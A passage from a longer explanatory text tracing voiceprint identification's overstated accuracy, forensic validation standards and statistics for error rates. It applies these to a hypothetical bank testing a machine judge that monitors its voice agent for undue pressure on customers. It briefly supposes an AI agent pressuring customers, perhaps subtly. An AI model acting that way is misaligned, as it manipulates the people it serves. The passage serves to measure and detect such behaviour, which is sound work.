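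The publicity began before the *Nature* paper appeared. Science News' *“Voiceprints” Useful for Identification* (1962) came out in June. A July item in an engineering magazine, *Voiceprints, like fingerprints, may be unique and almost unchangeable* (1962), reported that trained people had been right in more than 97% of about 25,000 decisions. A sample that large can give a precise estimate of accuracy on an easy task, but it doesn't show how people would do on a harder one. Kersta titled another of his 1962 presentations "Voiceprint-Identification Infallibility".

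He also had a commercial interest. His company, Voiceprint Laboratories, owned the trade name. He made and sold spectrographs, and he profited from training and certifying examiners. In 1966 he became the first person to testify as an expert in the method. None of this makes his results false, but much of his evidence came from unpublished experiments that other scientists couldn't examine. Two other teams ran their own experiments in 1967 and 1968, and both found much higher error rates.

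### The Michigan study

The Michigan State Police had sent two officers to Kersta's course and wanted stronger evidence. They used a US Department of Justice grant to fund research whose stated goals included "to validate" Kersta's method, which is different from testing whether it worked. Oscar Tosi, a speech scientist at Michigan State University, ran the main study. He had also taken the course, but he designed a much harder test than Kersta's.

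Tosi recorded 250 male students saying nine words in isolation, in identical sentences and in different sentences. He recruited 29 examiners, mostly through newspaper advertisements, and trained them for about a month. Working alone or in groups of two or three, they compared an unknown voice with 10, 20 or 40 known ones. In the "open" trials, the unknown speaker might not be among the known ones. The examiners could not listen to the recordings and had to reach a verdict every time. Each verdict took about 15 minutes on average.

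There were 486 kinds of task. Nine examiners or groups did each kind four times, first with nine words and later with six, for a total of 34,992 trials. These are the error rates for three conditions in the first round:

| Condition | Wrong person named | Speaker missed | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed set, one recording session, isolated words | 0.51% | n/a | 0.51% |
| Open set, separate sessions, identical sentences | 4.22% | 10.13% | 14.35% |
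| Open set, separate sessions, different sentences | 6.43% | 11.83% | 18.26% |

Tosi therefore confirmed Kersta's low error rate under conditions like Kersta's. He also showed that this rate was a poor guide to accuracy in police work, since examiners made 36 times as many errors in the harder of the two conditions he considered realistic.

Even the last row looks better than it should. Its percentages are shares of all the trials, but the speaker was among the known voices in only half of them. The report's other figures make it possible to work out the number of verdicts of each kind:

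| | Right person named | Wrong person named | Nobody named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker present (972 trials) | 690 | 52 | 230 |
| Speaker absent (972 trials) | n/a | 73 | 899 |

When the speaker was present, the examiners missed him 23.7% of the time, twice the rate in the first table. They named somebody in 815 trials and were wrong in 125, so about 15% of their identifications were false. A jury that hears an examiner identify the defendant needs to know this figure, not the 6.43%.

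The 15% also depends on how often the real speaker was among the known voices. If he had been there in only one trial in ten, about half the identifications would have been false. On the other hand, the examiners compared each caller with 10 to 40 people, which gave them more chances of an accidental match than a single suspect would have.

### The Tosi extrapolation

Tosi expected professionals in real cases to do better than his examiners, an argument that became known as the "Tosi extrapolation". The Michigan State Police report sets out his reasons.

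One of Tosi's arguments was that professionals can decline to answer. His examiners had marked about 60% of their wrong verdicts as uncertain, so he reasoned that letting them withhold uncertain verdicts would have removed those errors. In the condition with different sentences, this might have cut the 125 false identifications to about 50. But examiners who withhold uncertain verdicts also withhold some correct ones. If they had been uncertain about half of their 690 correct identifications, 345 correct and 50 false ones would have been left, and the share that were false would have fallen only from 15% to 13%.

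The benefit therefore depends on how much more often examiners doubt their wrong verdicts than their right ones. Poza and Begault add that professionals had no objective criteria for deciding when a recording was good enough, so experience alone couldn't guarantee fewer false identifications.

Professionals could also listen to the recordings. This was reasonable, because one of the teams that tested spectrograms in the 1960s found that people identified speakers better by ear than from spectrograms, though its observers had little training. But Tosi had excluded listening, so he had no results for the two methods together and called for a study of them. Using both may help less than it seems, since an examiner who has heard a resemblance may then be more inclined to see one in the spectrograms.

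Tosi expected professionals to take more time and care as well, because a mistake could harm an innocent person and their own reputations, but he offered no measurements to support this. The risk to their reputations can also discourage testing. Poza and Begault say that a proven false identification usually ends an examiner's career, which may be why some examiners object to procedures that could expose one.

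Finally, Tosi argued that police usually have only a few suspects, whose voices should vary about as much as those of his students. Having fewer candidates does make an accidental match less likely. In his study, accuracy fell from about 93% with 10 known voices to 90% with 40. But suspects aren't a random sample. Police may suspect a man partly because a witness thought he sounded like the caller. In that case, a second finding that the voices are alike adds little evidence.

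None of the differences that Tosi counted made a professional's task harder. He recognized that researchers still had to test disguised voices and recordings made more than a month apart, but he didn't treat either as a reason to expect more errors.

The Michigan report also describes two small tests by the university's School of Criminal Justice that came closer to police conditions. In the first, which used recordings made in a dormitory reading room and lobby, two examiners averaged 70% accuracy. In the second, which used recordings of people at a cashier's window with typewriters, adding machines and conversation in the background, they averaged 59%. One examiner had learned the method only from lectures and colleagues, so these results don't show how accurate two fully trained examiners would have been. But they don't support the idea that accuracy improves outside the laboratory.

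### The objections and the 1979 report

Speech scientists had warned about voiceprints before Tosi's results came out. A committee of the Acoustical Society of America asked some of its members to review the method, and they published their findings as *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms* (Bolt, Cooper and colleagues, 1970). They compared voice patterns with fingerprints, examined the experiments and considered what proper validation would require. They were mainly concerned that courts were hearing this evidence before anyone had validated the method in controlled experiments.

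Poza and Begault cite further observations that the same scientists published in 1973 to argue that real conditions would almost certainly raise error rates. Telephone lines and recorders distort speech, people's voices vary more outside the laboratory, and suspects may already sound like the caller.

In March 1976, the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the method. Koenig's *Results of the National Academy of Sciences' Study* summarizes the report that the Academy's National Research Council published in February 1979. Tosi helped write the report, as did Bolt and two of his fellow critics from 1970, so both sides were represented.

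The committee found that accuracy varied widely with the voices, recording conditions, equipment, examiner's skill and what the examiner knew about the case. The available error rates covered only a few of the combinations of these factors that occur in practice, and the committee concluded that courts and legislators could not adequately judge the method's reliability from them. The method assumes that speech varies less, or differently, within one person than between people, and the committee found too little evidence for this assumption.

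The committee took no position on whether courts should admit voiceprint evidence, but recommended that any witness who used it explain its limitations. It also called for more research and for a national body to test and certify examiners. It did not consider the examiners' own association broad enough to do this.

The FBI kept using the method for investigative leads but did not let its examiners testify about the results. Koenig later explained that the examination was inconclusive and that its error rate under specific investigative conditions was unknown. By mid-1993, the FBI and the New York City police had the only government laboratories in the country that still regularly compared spectrograms. According to Morrison and Thompson, the FBI kept using spectrograms in investigations until 2011, when it switched to automatic comparison.

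### Why casework can't supply an error rate

In 1986 Koenig published a survey of the FBI's voice examinations that reported very low error rates. A casework survey can count only the errors that somebody discovers, and in most cases nobody knows for certain who was speaking. Its advantage is that it draws on real recordings and working professionals, which laboratory studies lack.

The Michigan State Police's records illustrate the problem. By the end of the project, police examiners had compared 673 voices in 291 cases, most often for obscene phone calls. They identified 105 people, eliminated 172 and gave no definite opinion on the other 396. In 30 cases, the people they had identified later confessed or made admissions. The police found no proof that any identification was wrong.

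The police also acknowledged that they couldn't always learn how cases had turned out, so this doesn't show that the error rate was zero. If 10 of the 105 identifications were wrong and each mistake had a 10% chance of being discovered, there would be a 35% chance that none of them were (0.9¹⁰).

Confessions are weak confirmation too. Police who believe they have a match may press the suspect harder and stop looking for others, and suspects may confess because they hear that a machine has identified them. An examiner who knows about other evidence against a suspect may also be more willing to declare a match. A confession then partly confirms that other evidence rather than the examiner's reading of the voice.

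Case outcomes are especially unlikely to reveal that an examiner missed a speaker. When an examiner eliminates a guilty suspect, the police may drop the case, and the mistake is never discovered. Tosi's examiners missed speakers more often than they named the wrong person, so most errors in casework may go unnoticed.

Another weakness is that the examiners gave a definite opinion on only 41% of the voices. Even if all of those opinions had been right, this would have shown only that the examiners were accurate on the recordings they chose to judge, not how accurate they would be on harder ones or how a less cautious examiner would do.

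The 1979 committee had already said that error rates reported for specific cases could be little more than informed guesses. Koenig himself wrote in 1993, seven years after his survey, that the actual error rate under most investigative conditions was unknown.

### What careful examiners can claim

Spectrograms do contain some information about the speaker. Even in the condition with different sentences, Tosi's examiners picked the right person out of 10 to 40 in 71% of the trials where he was present. Guessing would have succeeded at most 10% of the time.

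Poza and Begault defend a modest version of voiceprint identification, in which the examiner both listens and compares spectrograms. They accept that no reliable error rate exists for real cases and that Kersta and Tosi overstated the method's accuracy. Both are audio forensics consultants, so they have an interest in the method's survival, but Poza also helped write the skeptical survey of earlier research in the Michigan report. They argue that an examiner with good recordings and a careful procedure can give a court useful evidence, provided the court hears about the limitations.

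Examiners often compared the caller with a single person whom they knew to be the suspect. Poza and Begault's main safeguard is a lineup that adds at least three or four other people saying the same words, with nothing to make the suspect's recording stand out. Preferably, the examiner would judge each voice before hearing the next, without knowing which was the suspect's. If a lineup is impossible, Poza and Begault would treat the result only as a lead for investigators.

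A lineup doesn't help when a defense lawyer hires the examiner to show that the client was not the caller, because a biased examiner could reject every voice. One proposal for these cases is to coach the client to imitate the caller's phrasing as closely as possible. About a week later, the client reads the words again to show how much his speech varies. If large differences from the caller persist through both sessions, they are some evidence that the client wasn't the caller.

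These are sensible ways to reduce bias, but they don't show how often the resulting verdicts are right. A witness who explained the limitations fully would have to say that nobody knows how much weight a match deserves, and it is unclear how a jury should use that. The method makes more sense as a source of leads, because investigators can look for other evidence before anyone relies on the match.

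### Errors of inference

The most important mistake was to apply an error rate from an easy task to a hard one, and it occurred even in the Michigan report. The chapter by the School of Criminal Justice says that Tosi expected a properly trained examiner to achieve about 1% error in actual cases. Tosi's discussion of real cases does not include this figure. The 1% resembles his error rate for isolated words and a closed set, while his more realistic conditions gave 14% and 18%. A bank that chose a machine judge because of its score on clear studio recordings would make the same mistake.

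An examiner had to decide what each spectrogram meant, but people also treated the method as objective because a machine drew the picture. Tosi considered it an advantage that examiners could show the similarities in court to support their opinions. But an examiner's explanation could prime a jury, much as suggested phrases primed Fraser's listeners. In Popular Science's *Graphing the Voice of Terror*, a reporter looks at a very noisy spectrogram with an examiner's coaching and writes, "I imagine I can see the underlying formant bars".

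Certification gave examiners more credibility than it should have. The School of Criminal Justice recommended training them until they reached 99% accuracy on closed trials, where the caller is always among the candidates, so even a perfect score would not have shown that they could recognize when the caller was absent. Koenig describes a Los Angeles case, decided in 1992, in which three certified examiners identified a suspect with high confidence and two others eliminated the same person. At least two of the five were wrong, and because all five were certified, certification could not be used to tell which.

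The method's supporters also explained away bad results. The School of Criminal Justice's tests had accuracies of 70% and 59%. The school called them a "negative experiment" but concluded that examiners need proper training. That may be right, but the tests differed from Tosi's in both recordings and examiners, so the results can't show which caused the low accuracy. To find out, the researchers could have given the same noisy recordings to Tosi's best examiners.

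## Measuring a reviewer's error rate and correcting for it

Nobody knew how often voiceprint examiners were wrong in real cases, because nobody had tested enough of them on realistic recordings with known answers. Researchers call this validation. The bank can validate both its machine judge and the people who listen to calls, and it needs two numbers for each. Sensitivity is the share of calls with undue pressure that the reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of harmless calls that the reviewer doesn't flag. With both numbers, the bank can estimate how common pressure is even if the reviewer makes many mistakes.

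### Designing the test

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), explains how to validate methods in which an examiner compares two patterns, such as fingerprints, marks on bullets or voices. When the comparison depends on human judgment, the report treats the examiner as a "black box". Researchers can't inspect the reasoning, so they give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the errors. The same approach suits a machine judge, because its explanations may not describe how it reached its verdicts.

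PCAST set six criteria for these studies:

- They include enough examiners and enough samples, and the samples resemble those in real cases.
- Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the right answers.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance.
- People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the work.
- Other scientists can get the data, software and results.
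- Several separate groups reach similar conclusions.

The first criterion matters most to the bank, because an unrealistic test can be very misleading. In closed-set tests of firearms examiners, the right gun is always among the candidates, as the right speaker was in Tosi's easiest trials. PCAST (2017), in a reply to its critics, reported that such tests had understated the rates of false matches and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100.

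As with voiceprints, counting known mistakes can't replace testing. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the FBI knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. Later FBI studies found a rate of roughly one in several hundred.

Sometimes better evidence later shows which of a reviewer's judgments were correct. FBI scientists used DNA to recheck pairs of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable under a microscope, and 11% of the pairs came from different people. As in Tosi's study, this percentage of matches that were false differs from the rate at which examiners match pairs from different sources.

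*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) gives more specific advice for voices. The tester should give the software same-speaker and different-speaker pairs of recordings that match the recording conditions of the case, as Basu and colleagues did, and exclude anyone whose voice helped train it. If the practitioner can't find or make suitable recordings, Morrison and colleagues recommend abandoning the comparison. By that standard, a judge the bank has tested only on English calls shouldn't review Polish ones.

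Deciding whether test recordings are similar enough to those in the case takes judgment, which could be biased. Morrison and colleagues accept this because the practitioner makes the decision before seeing the case's result. They also suggest comparing that result with the test results. If the test produced likelihood ratios of up to 100 and the case produces one of 10,000, something has probably gone wrong.

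Their standard for accuracy is low. A system is good enough to use if it is well calibrated and its Cllr is below 1, meaning that its answers are better than none. This standard is workable because a weak but well-calibrated system gives likelihood ratios close to 1, so the court can see that it shouldn't rely on them much. A machine judge that reports only "pressure" or "no pressure" doesn't show how strong the evidence is, so the bank has to know the judge's error rates.

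### Inconclusive answers

Reviewers often say they can't tell, and the way testers count those answers can greatly change the error rate. PCAST gives an extreme example in which examiners make 1,000 comparisons, call 990 inconclusive and declare 10 false matches. Dividing the errors by all the comparisons gives an error rate of 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong. PCAST therefore wants courts to hear the error rate among definite answers.

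Maria Cuellar, a statistician and co-author of *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), told the magazine Undark that many of these studies count "inconclusive" as correct, which no teacher would do when marking an exam. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), a reported error rate of 1% could in principle become 50% if researchers counted every inconclusive answer as wrong. Cuellar claims that nobody knows the true rate, not that it is 50%.

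Counting every inconclusive answer as wrong would be unfair. "Inconclusive" is a useful answer when the line was too poor for the reviewer to judge the call, but not when the reviewer gives it whenever a decision looks risky. The safest course is to report correct, wrong and inconclusive answers separately for calls with and without pressure, and to have a second reviewer attempt the inconclusive ones.

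### What a perfect score can show

Suppose the bank slips 60 calls with known pressure into the judge's work, and the judge flags them all. Its true miss rate needn't be zero. A judge that misses 2% of such calls would still catch all 60 about 30% of the time. To find the highest miss rate that remains plausible, statisticians look for the rate *p* at which a perfect score on *n* cases would happen only 5% of the time:

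$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 calls, *p* is 4.9%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the judge misses no more than about 5% of such calls. PCAST gives the corresponding limits as 3% after 100 perfect answers and 26% after 10, and wants juries to be told the limit rather than an error rate of zero. The bank would need 299 calls without a miss to bring its limit below 1%.

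This calculation assumes the calls are independent. If the bank makes its 60 calls by having six actors read the same ten scripts, and the judge's success depends mostly on the script, the bank has run closer to ten tests than 60. The limit could then be nearer 26%.

If the judge catches 48 of the 60, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 88%.

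### Blind tests in Houston

People may work differently when they know they are being tested. PCAST therefore recommended hiding tests among real cases, as US airport security does when it sends weapons through its own checkpoints, but considered it too early to require this of forensic laboratories. The Houston Forensic Science Center had already started hiding tests among its cases.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes the laboratory's tests of its firearms examiners, who judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or two cartridge cases. The quality division fired the guns, packaged the evidence as the police would and submitted it as an ordinary case, aiming for these tests to make up about 5% of the examiners' caseload. It marked some items with ultraviolet ink so it could later tell which gun had fired them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the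 Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that case managers stand between the people who request tests and the analysts, and that blind testing would hardly be possible without them.

Between December 2015 and June 2021, 11 examiners completed 51 such cases. Leaving out unusable items and those whose source the laboratory couldn't establish, the comparisons came out like this:

| Truth | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
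| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 |

This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than "no errors in 529 comparisons" suggests. The worst mistake is to match bullets from different guns, and the examiners gave a definite answer on only 37 pairs that came from different guns. If those 37 answers were independent, an error rate as high as 7.8% would still be plausible even though none were wrong. The real upper limit is probably higher, because the same bullet could appear in several comparisons. Two examiners also agreed on each verdict, and the second could normally see the first one's conclusion.

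The many inconclusive answers may reflect hard cases rather than timid examiners. The laboratory chose difficult comparisons on purpose, including some with guns that mark bullets poorly. Examiners were inconclusive on 62% of bullet comparisons and 22% of cartridge case comparisons, since cartridge cases carry marks from more parts of the gun. Neuman and colleagues warn that the rates may not match those in ordinary work.

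The test was also not always blind. The laboratory offered a gift card to examiners who spotted a test and charged them a dollar if they wrongly suspected a real case. One examiner recognized a test because the gun smelled too old. Undark reports that three of the 11 examiners identified mock samples. A reanalysis, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), found that examiners who knew they were being tested were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". If examiners in open studies do the same, those studies understate how often examiners would give a wrong definite answer in real work.

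Other researchers dispute the reanalysis, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation after complaints. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory and worked on the paper, told Undark that something seems to change when examiners know about a test, but that 11 people in one laboratory may not represent the roughly 900 examiners nationwide.

The laboratory also tests other departments. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center, reports that the laboratory inserted 376 fingerprints into 144 blind cases over two years. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) lists audio and video among the sections covered. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) records blind tests in its multimedia section in 2025.

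The bank could run blind tests with far less effort. Its calls are files in a queue, so a planted call has no packaging or smell that could reveal it as a test.

### The dispute over PCAST's criteria

Forensic organizations and the US Department of Justice objected to PCAST's report. On the day it appeared, the department said PCAST had overlooked numerous studies that seemed to meet its criteria. PCAST asked the department and others to name them, and considered more than 400 papers from 26 respondents. By PCAST's account, the department replied in December 2016 that it had no studies to add.

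Many forensic organizations argued that training, experience, certification and research on how patterns vary could also establish that a method works. PCAST answered that these are valuable but can't show how often examiners get the right answer, and that no respondent had proposed another way to find out. A subcommittee of fingerprint specialists accepted the need for black-box studies but feared they would take scarce money from research on replacing human judgment with measurement. PCAST agreed that such research was the better investment for methods that had already passed their tests, as fingerprint comparison had.

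In January 2021 the Department of Justice rejected PCAST's criteria themselves. It denied that pattern comparison is a branch of measurement science, and it denied that black-box studies meeting all the criteria are the only way to establish error rates. According to Forensic Resources' summary, the department argued that examiners report conclusions in words rather than magnitudes, that science has no single recognized way to validate a method, and that no single error rate fits every laboratory, examiner and case. The Innocence Project (2021) disputed the argument about measurement and called on the department to retract its statement.

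Voice experts have had a similar debate. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), a reply to Morrison, defends competency tests for experts who combine listening with acoustic measurements and rejects the idea that only one kind of validation is acceptable.

The department is right that error rates vary. Houston's results differ greatly between bullets and cartridge cases, and Morrison and colleagues also hold that a system's measured performance depends on the test recordings. This variation is a reason to test under more conditions and still report an error rate, as doctors do for blood tests even though the figure may not fit a particular patient.

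The department's objection to treating the criteria as all-or-nothing is stronger. A blind test run by the bank's own staff on real phone lines would fail PCAST's requirement of independence, but the bank would still learn more from it than from a vendor's score on studio recordings. No argument in this dispute shows how to measure a reviewer's error rate without known answers.

### Planting behavior in recordings

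The bank can get calls with known answers by adding pressure to calls that had none, much as Ivry and Watanabe made harmless conversations unsafe by replacing one turn. It could use actors for pressure that lies in the tone, as in its test of the judge's grounding. The bank could also have staff pose as customers and instruct a test copy of its voice model to pressure them, which produces a complete conversation instead of one altered line.

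A careful version would go like this:

1. The bank defines undue pressure and several levels of severity before it makes any recordings.
2. It selects calls that resemble its real ones in language, length and line quality, and several people listen to confirm that they are harmless.
3. It inserts the behavior and applies the same phone compression that real calls undergo.
4. It makes a sham edit to other harmless calls, replacing a line with a new recording of the same words in the same tone.
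5. It puts all these calls into the ordinary queue, and someone outside the review team keeps the answers.

The sham edits test whether the judge reacts to the editing itself. If it flags 30% of the calls with sham edits but only 2% of untouched ones, it may have flagged many of the planted calls because of the splice. The bank must also keep planted calls out of its customer records and statistics, as the Houston laboratory kept its mock evidence out of a national ballistics database.

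The main objection is that made cases are easier than natural ones. Actors exaggerate, and staff plant the kinds of pressure they can imagine, while a voice model might learn a subtler kind that nobody thought to record. The bias can also go the other way, as in Houston, where staff deliberately chose difficult evidence. But they still struggle to make test bullets look as though they had passed through a person and hit a wall.

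Grading the planted calls by severity shows which cases reviewers miss. Ivry and Watanabe's listeners missed only milder cases, a pattern that an average over all levels would hide. If most pressure in real calls is mild, the bank should use the error rate for mild cases.

The bank can also check the judge against real cases it learned about in other ways. Suppose customers complain about 40 calls, an investigation confirms pressure in all of them, and the judge had flagged only 22. Its sensitivity on those calls is 55%, compared with, say, 80% on the planted calls. Neither number is fully reliable, because people complain only about pressure they notice, but a gap that large suggests that the planted calls were too easy.

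Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a reviewer's judgments. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares testing examiners' proficiency to calibrating an instrument. An instrument that passes may still give bad readings in the field, but there is no basis for calling it accurate if it fails.

### Moving the threshold

Many machine judges produce a score, and the bank decides how high the score must be to flag a call. A lower threshold catches more bad calls but also flags more good ones. PCAST describes the same tradeoff in pattern comparison, where a looser rule for declaring a match misses fewer true matches but accepts more false ones.

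The table gives an invented example with 10,000 calls, 130 of which contain pressure. The last column shows the time needed to listen to every flagged call at ten minutes each.

| Flag calls scoring above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad calls caught | Bad calls missed | False alarms | Listening time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 78 | 52 | 49 | 21 hours |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 104 | 26 | 197 | 50 hours |
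| 40 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 120 | 10 | 987 | 185 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 adds about six false alarms for each extra bad call caught. Lowering it again to 40 adds about 50 for each. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed bad call does and what happens after a call is flagged. If a person listens to the call, a false alarm wastes ten minutes. If software cuts the customer off, as OpenAI's voice classifier does, a false alarm does much more harm.

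A judge's sensitivity means little without its specificity, because a judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. The bank should also choose the threshold on one set of test calls and measure the error rates on another. If it tries 20 thresholds on the same calls and reports the best result, that result will be partly luck.

### From flags to a true rate

The share of calls that a judge flags isn't the share that contain pressure. Let *q* be the share flagged, π the true share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Flags come from bad calls that the judge catches and from good calls that it wrongly flags:

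$$q = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for π gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If the judge flags 3% of calls, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated true rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 calls, that means about 128 with pressure. The judge catches about 103 of them, so the other 197 of its 300 flags, about two thirds, are false. Most flags are false because good calls are so common that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the calls with pressure that the judge catches.

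The estimate is extremely sensitive to specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated share of calls with pressure |
| --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.5% |
| 0.98 | 1.3% |
| 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.96 | −1.3% |

At a specificity of 0.97, false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 0.96 the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a true rate, so either the result is due to chance or the specificity the bank measured doesn't apply to these calls. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 0.98, lowering sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.60 raises the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.7%.

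For a rare behavior, the bank therefore needs many harmless test calls. If the judge wrongly flags 10 out of 500, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 96.4% to 98.9%, which puts the behavior's estimated rate between zero and 2.4%. With 100 false alarms in 5,000 calls, the range for the estimated rate narrows to between 0.7% and 1.7%, before allowing for uncertainty about the sensitivity.

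Those calls have to actually be harmless. If the bank took 5,000 ordinary calls and assumed they were all harmless, the judge would flag about 3% of them, as it does every month, and the bank would record a specificity of 0.97. The formula would then give zero no matter how much pressure the agent was using.

If the flag rate later rises from 3% to 4% and the judge's accuracy stays the same, the estimate doubles to 2.6%. But a noisier phone line could cause the same rise by lowering the judge's specificity to 0.97, with no change in the agent's behavior. Planting calls every month would help the bank tell whether the agent's behavior or the judge's accuracy had changed.

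### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

The bank can also measure the judge's errors on real calls. People label a random sample, and the bank uses their disagreements with the judge to correct its figure for all the calls. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. For a simple rate, the estimate is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

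*f* is the judge's label (1 for a flag, 0 for none), *y* is the human label, *N* is the total number of calls, and *n* is the number in the sample. The first term is the judge's flag rate, and the second is its average error.

Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 calls, and people label 500 of the calls chosen at random. The judge flagged 15 of those 500, while people find pressure in seven, including five the judge flagged. The judge's average error is (7 − 15)/500, or −1.6 percentage points, and adding that to 3% gives a corrected estimate of 1.4%. The bank doesn't need planted calls or the judge's sensitivity and specificity to make this correction.

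In this example, though, the judge makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is about 0.7 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give the same 1.4% with a standard error of 0.5 points. The judge disagreed with people on 12 calls, more than the seven that contained pressure, so its labels add more noise than they remove.

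A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, about a third, the 500 labels become as useful as roughly 640 would be without a judge, a modest gain given how much software is involved.

The method works much better for common behaviors that a judge recognizes well. If agents state the price in half of all calls, and the judge disagrees with people 5% of the time, combining its labels with 500 human labels can give an estimate as precise as about 2,000 human labels would alone. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when a machine judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers who use an older model to grade a more capable one may therefore need more human labels than they hope.

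For rare behaviors, choosing which calls people hear can give a more precise count than sampling all calls at random. If 300 of 10,000 calls are flagged, people can listen to all 300 and then to a random sample of 500 unflagged calls, which takes 133 hours in total. If they find 103 bad calls among the flagged ones and one in the sample, the total number of bad calls is plausibly between 104 and about 195. If they instead spent the 133 hours on 800 calls chosen at random from all 10,000 and found 10 bad ones, the range would be about 68 to 229.

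### When the human labels are wrong

These corrections treat human labels as the truth. Even if people's mistakes are random and equally likely in both directions, a larger sample doesn't remove the error, because when a behavior is rare, there are many more good calls to mislabel. If the bank's listeners matched Ivry and Watanabe's, who caught 97% of calls with pressure and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones, they would report pressure in about 16% of calls when only 1.3% contained it. As the bank added labels, the corrected estimate would also approach 16%, and the bank would become more confident in it.

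A good judge can score poorly when it is measured against labels from even quite good listeners. Suppose the listeners catch 70% of the bad calls and wrongly flag only 1% of the good ones. Because bad calls are rare, more than half of the calls they label as pressure would be harmless. A perfect judge would leave those calls alone, so the bank would measure its sensitivity as 48%. Retraining the judge to agree with the labels would make it worse.

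The judge's measured accuracy will be too high if the people who supply the labels make the same mistakes as the judge. For example, if both trust polite wording, they will agree that a menacing but politely worded call is fine. Seeing the judge's verdict first could also sway people toward agreeing with it, so they should label each call before they see the verdict.

Some statistical methods estimate each reviewer's error rate without known answers, using the pattern of agreement among reviewers. The simplest of these methods assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, so they treat an error that reviewers share as the correct answer.

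Planted calls are a better check, because the bank can slip them into the human reviewers' work as well, measure the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, and apply Rogan and Gladen's formula to their labels. This works for questions whose answer doesn't depend on the listener, such as whether the agent asked again after a refusal. Whether a voice sounds menacing does depend on who hears it, so the planted answer is only the opinion of whoever approved the recording. If one careful panel hears menace in 1% of calls and another in 4%, the bank should report both figures and play the disputed calls to the people who have to set the rule.

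## Court rules for expert and machine evidence

Jurors in a trial about an anonymous phone call have the same difficulty as the bank's manager. They have to decide who was speaking, and much of the evidence is an expert's account that they can't check. A judge first decides whether the jury may hear the account (its admissibility), and the jurors then decide how much to believe it (its weight).

### The Frye and Daubert tests

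The older American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector. The court held that a scientific method must be generally accepted in its field before an expert can testify about its results. Judges then don't have to evaluate the science themselves, but they still have to decide whose acceptance counts. In the 1970s, 50 to 60 people in the United States practiced voiceprint identification, and acceptance of the method was nearly complete if a court treated them as the relevant field, but not if it treated speech science as the field.

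In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts. Several states still use the older test. Under *Daubert*, the judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable and may consider:

- whether anyone has tested it
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published the work
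- its known or potential error rate
- whether practitioners follow set standards
- whether the field generally accepts it

No single factor is decisive, and judges may consider others. The choice between the two tests would matter for the bank's machine judge, which might pass the *Frye* test if most banks used the same product, even though nobody had measured its errors on phone calls.

### Voiceprints in Raymond

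Somebody phoned the Washington police to report an officer in trouble, and a sergeant who responded came under fire and was wounded. Ernest Nash, an examiner with the Michigan State Police, compared spectrograms and concluded that a suspect named Albert Raymond had made the call. The trial judge, Gasch (1972), admitted this evidence in *United States v. Raymond*, mainly because of Tosi's study.

Gasch accepted most of the Tosi extrapolation. He noted that leaving out uncertain answers cut the false identification rate from 6% to about 2%, and that Nash had declined to give a definite answer in about 620 of some 1,250 comparisons. Tosi testified that the chance of Nash misidentifying someone was "negligible". The opinion cites no test of Nash on recordings with known answers.

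To gauge scientific opinion, Gasch relied on Peter Ladefoged, a phonetics professor who had criticized Kersta's work but changed his mind after reading Tosi's. Ladefoged had sent fifty leading experts a letter about his change of mind, and he concluded from their comments and from conversations at meetings that the field broadly agreed with him. That is a poor way to measure acceptance, because people who disagree with a letter may not answer it.

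Gasch added that voiceprints compared favorably with evidence courts already admitted, such as ballistics and boot tracks. But courts had admitted those methods without knowing their error rates either. When PCAST reviewed firearm and shoeprint comparison 44 years later, it still found too little research to establish they were valid.

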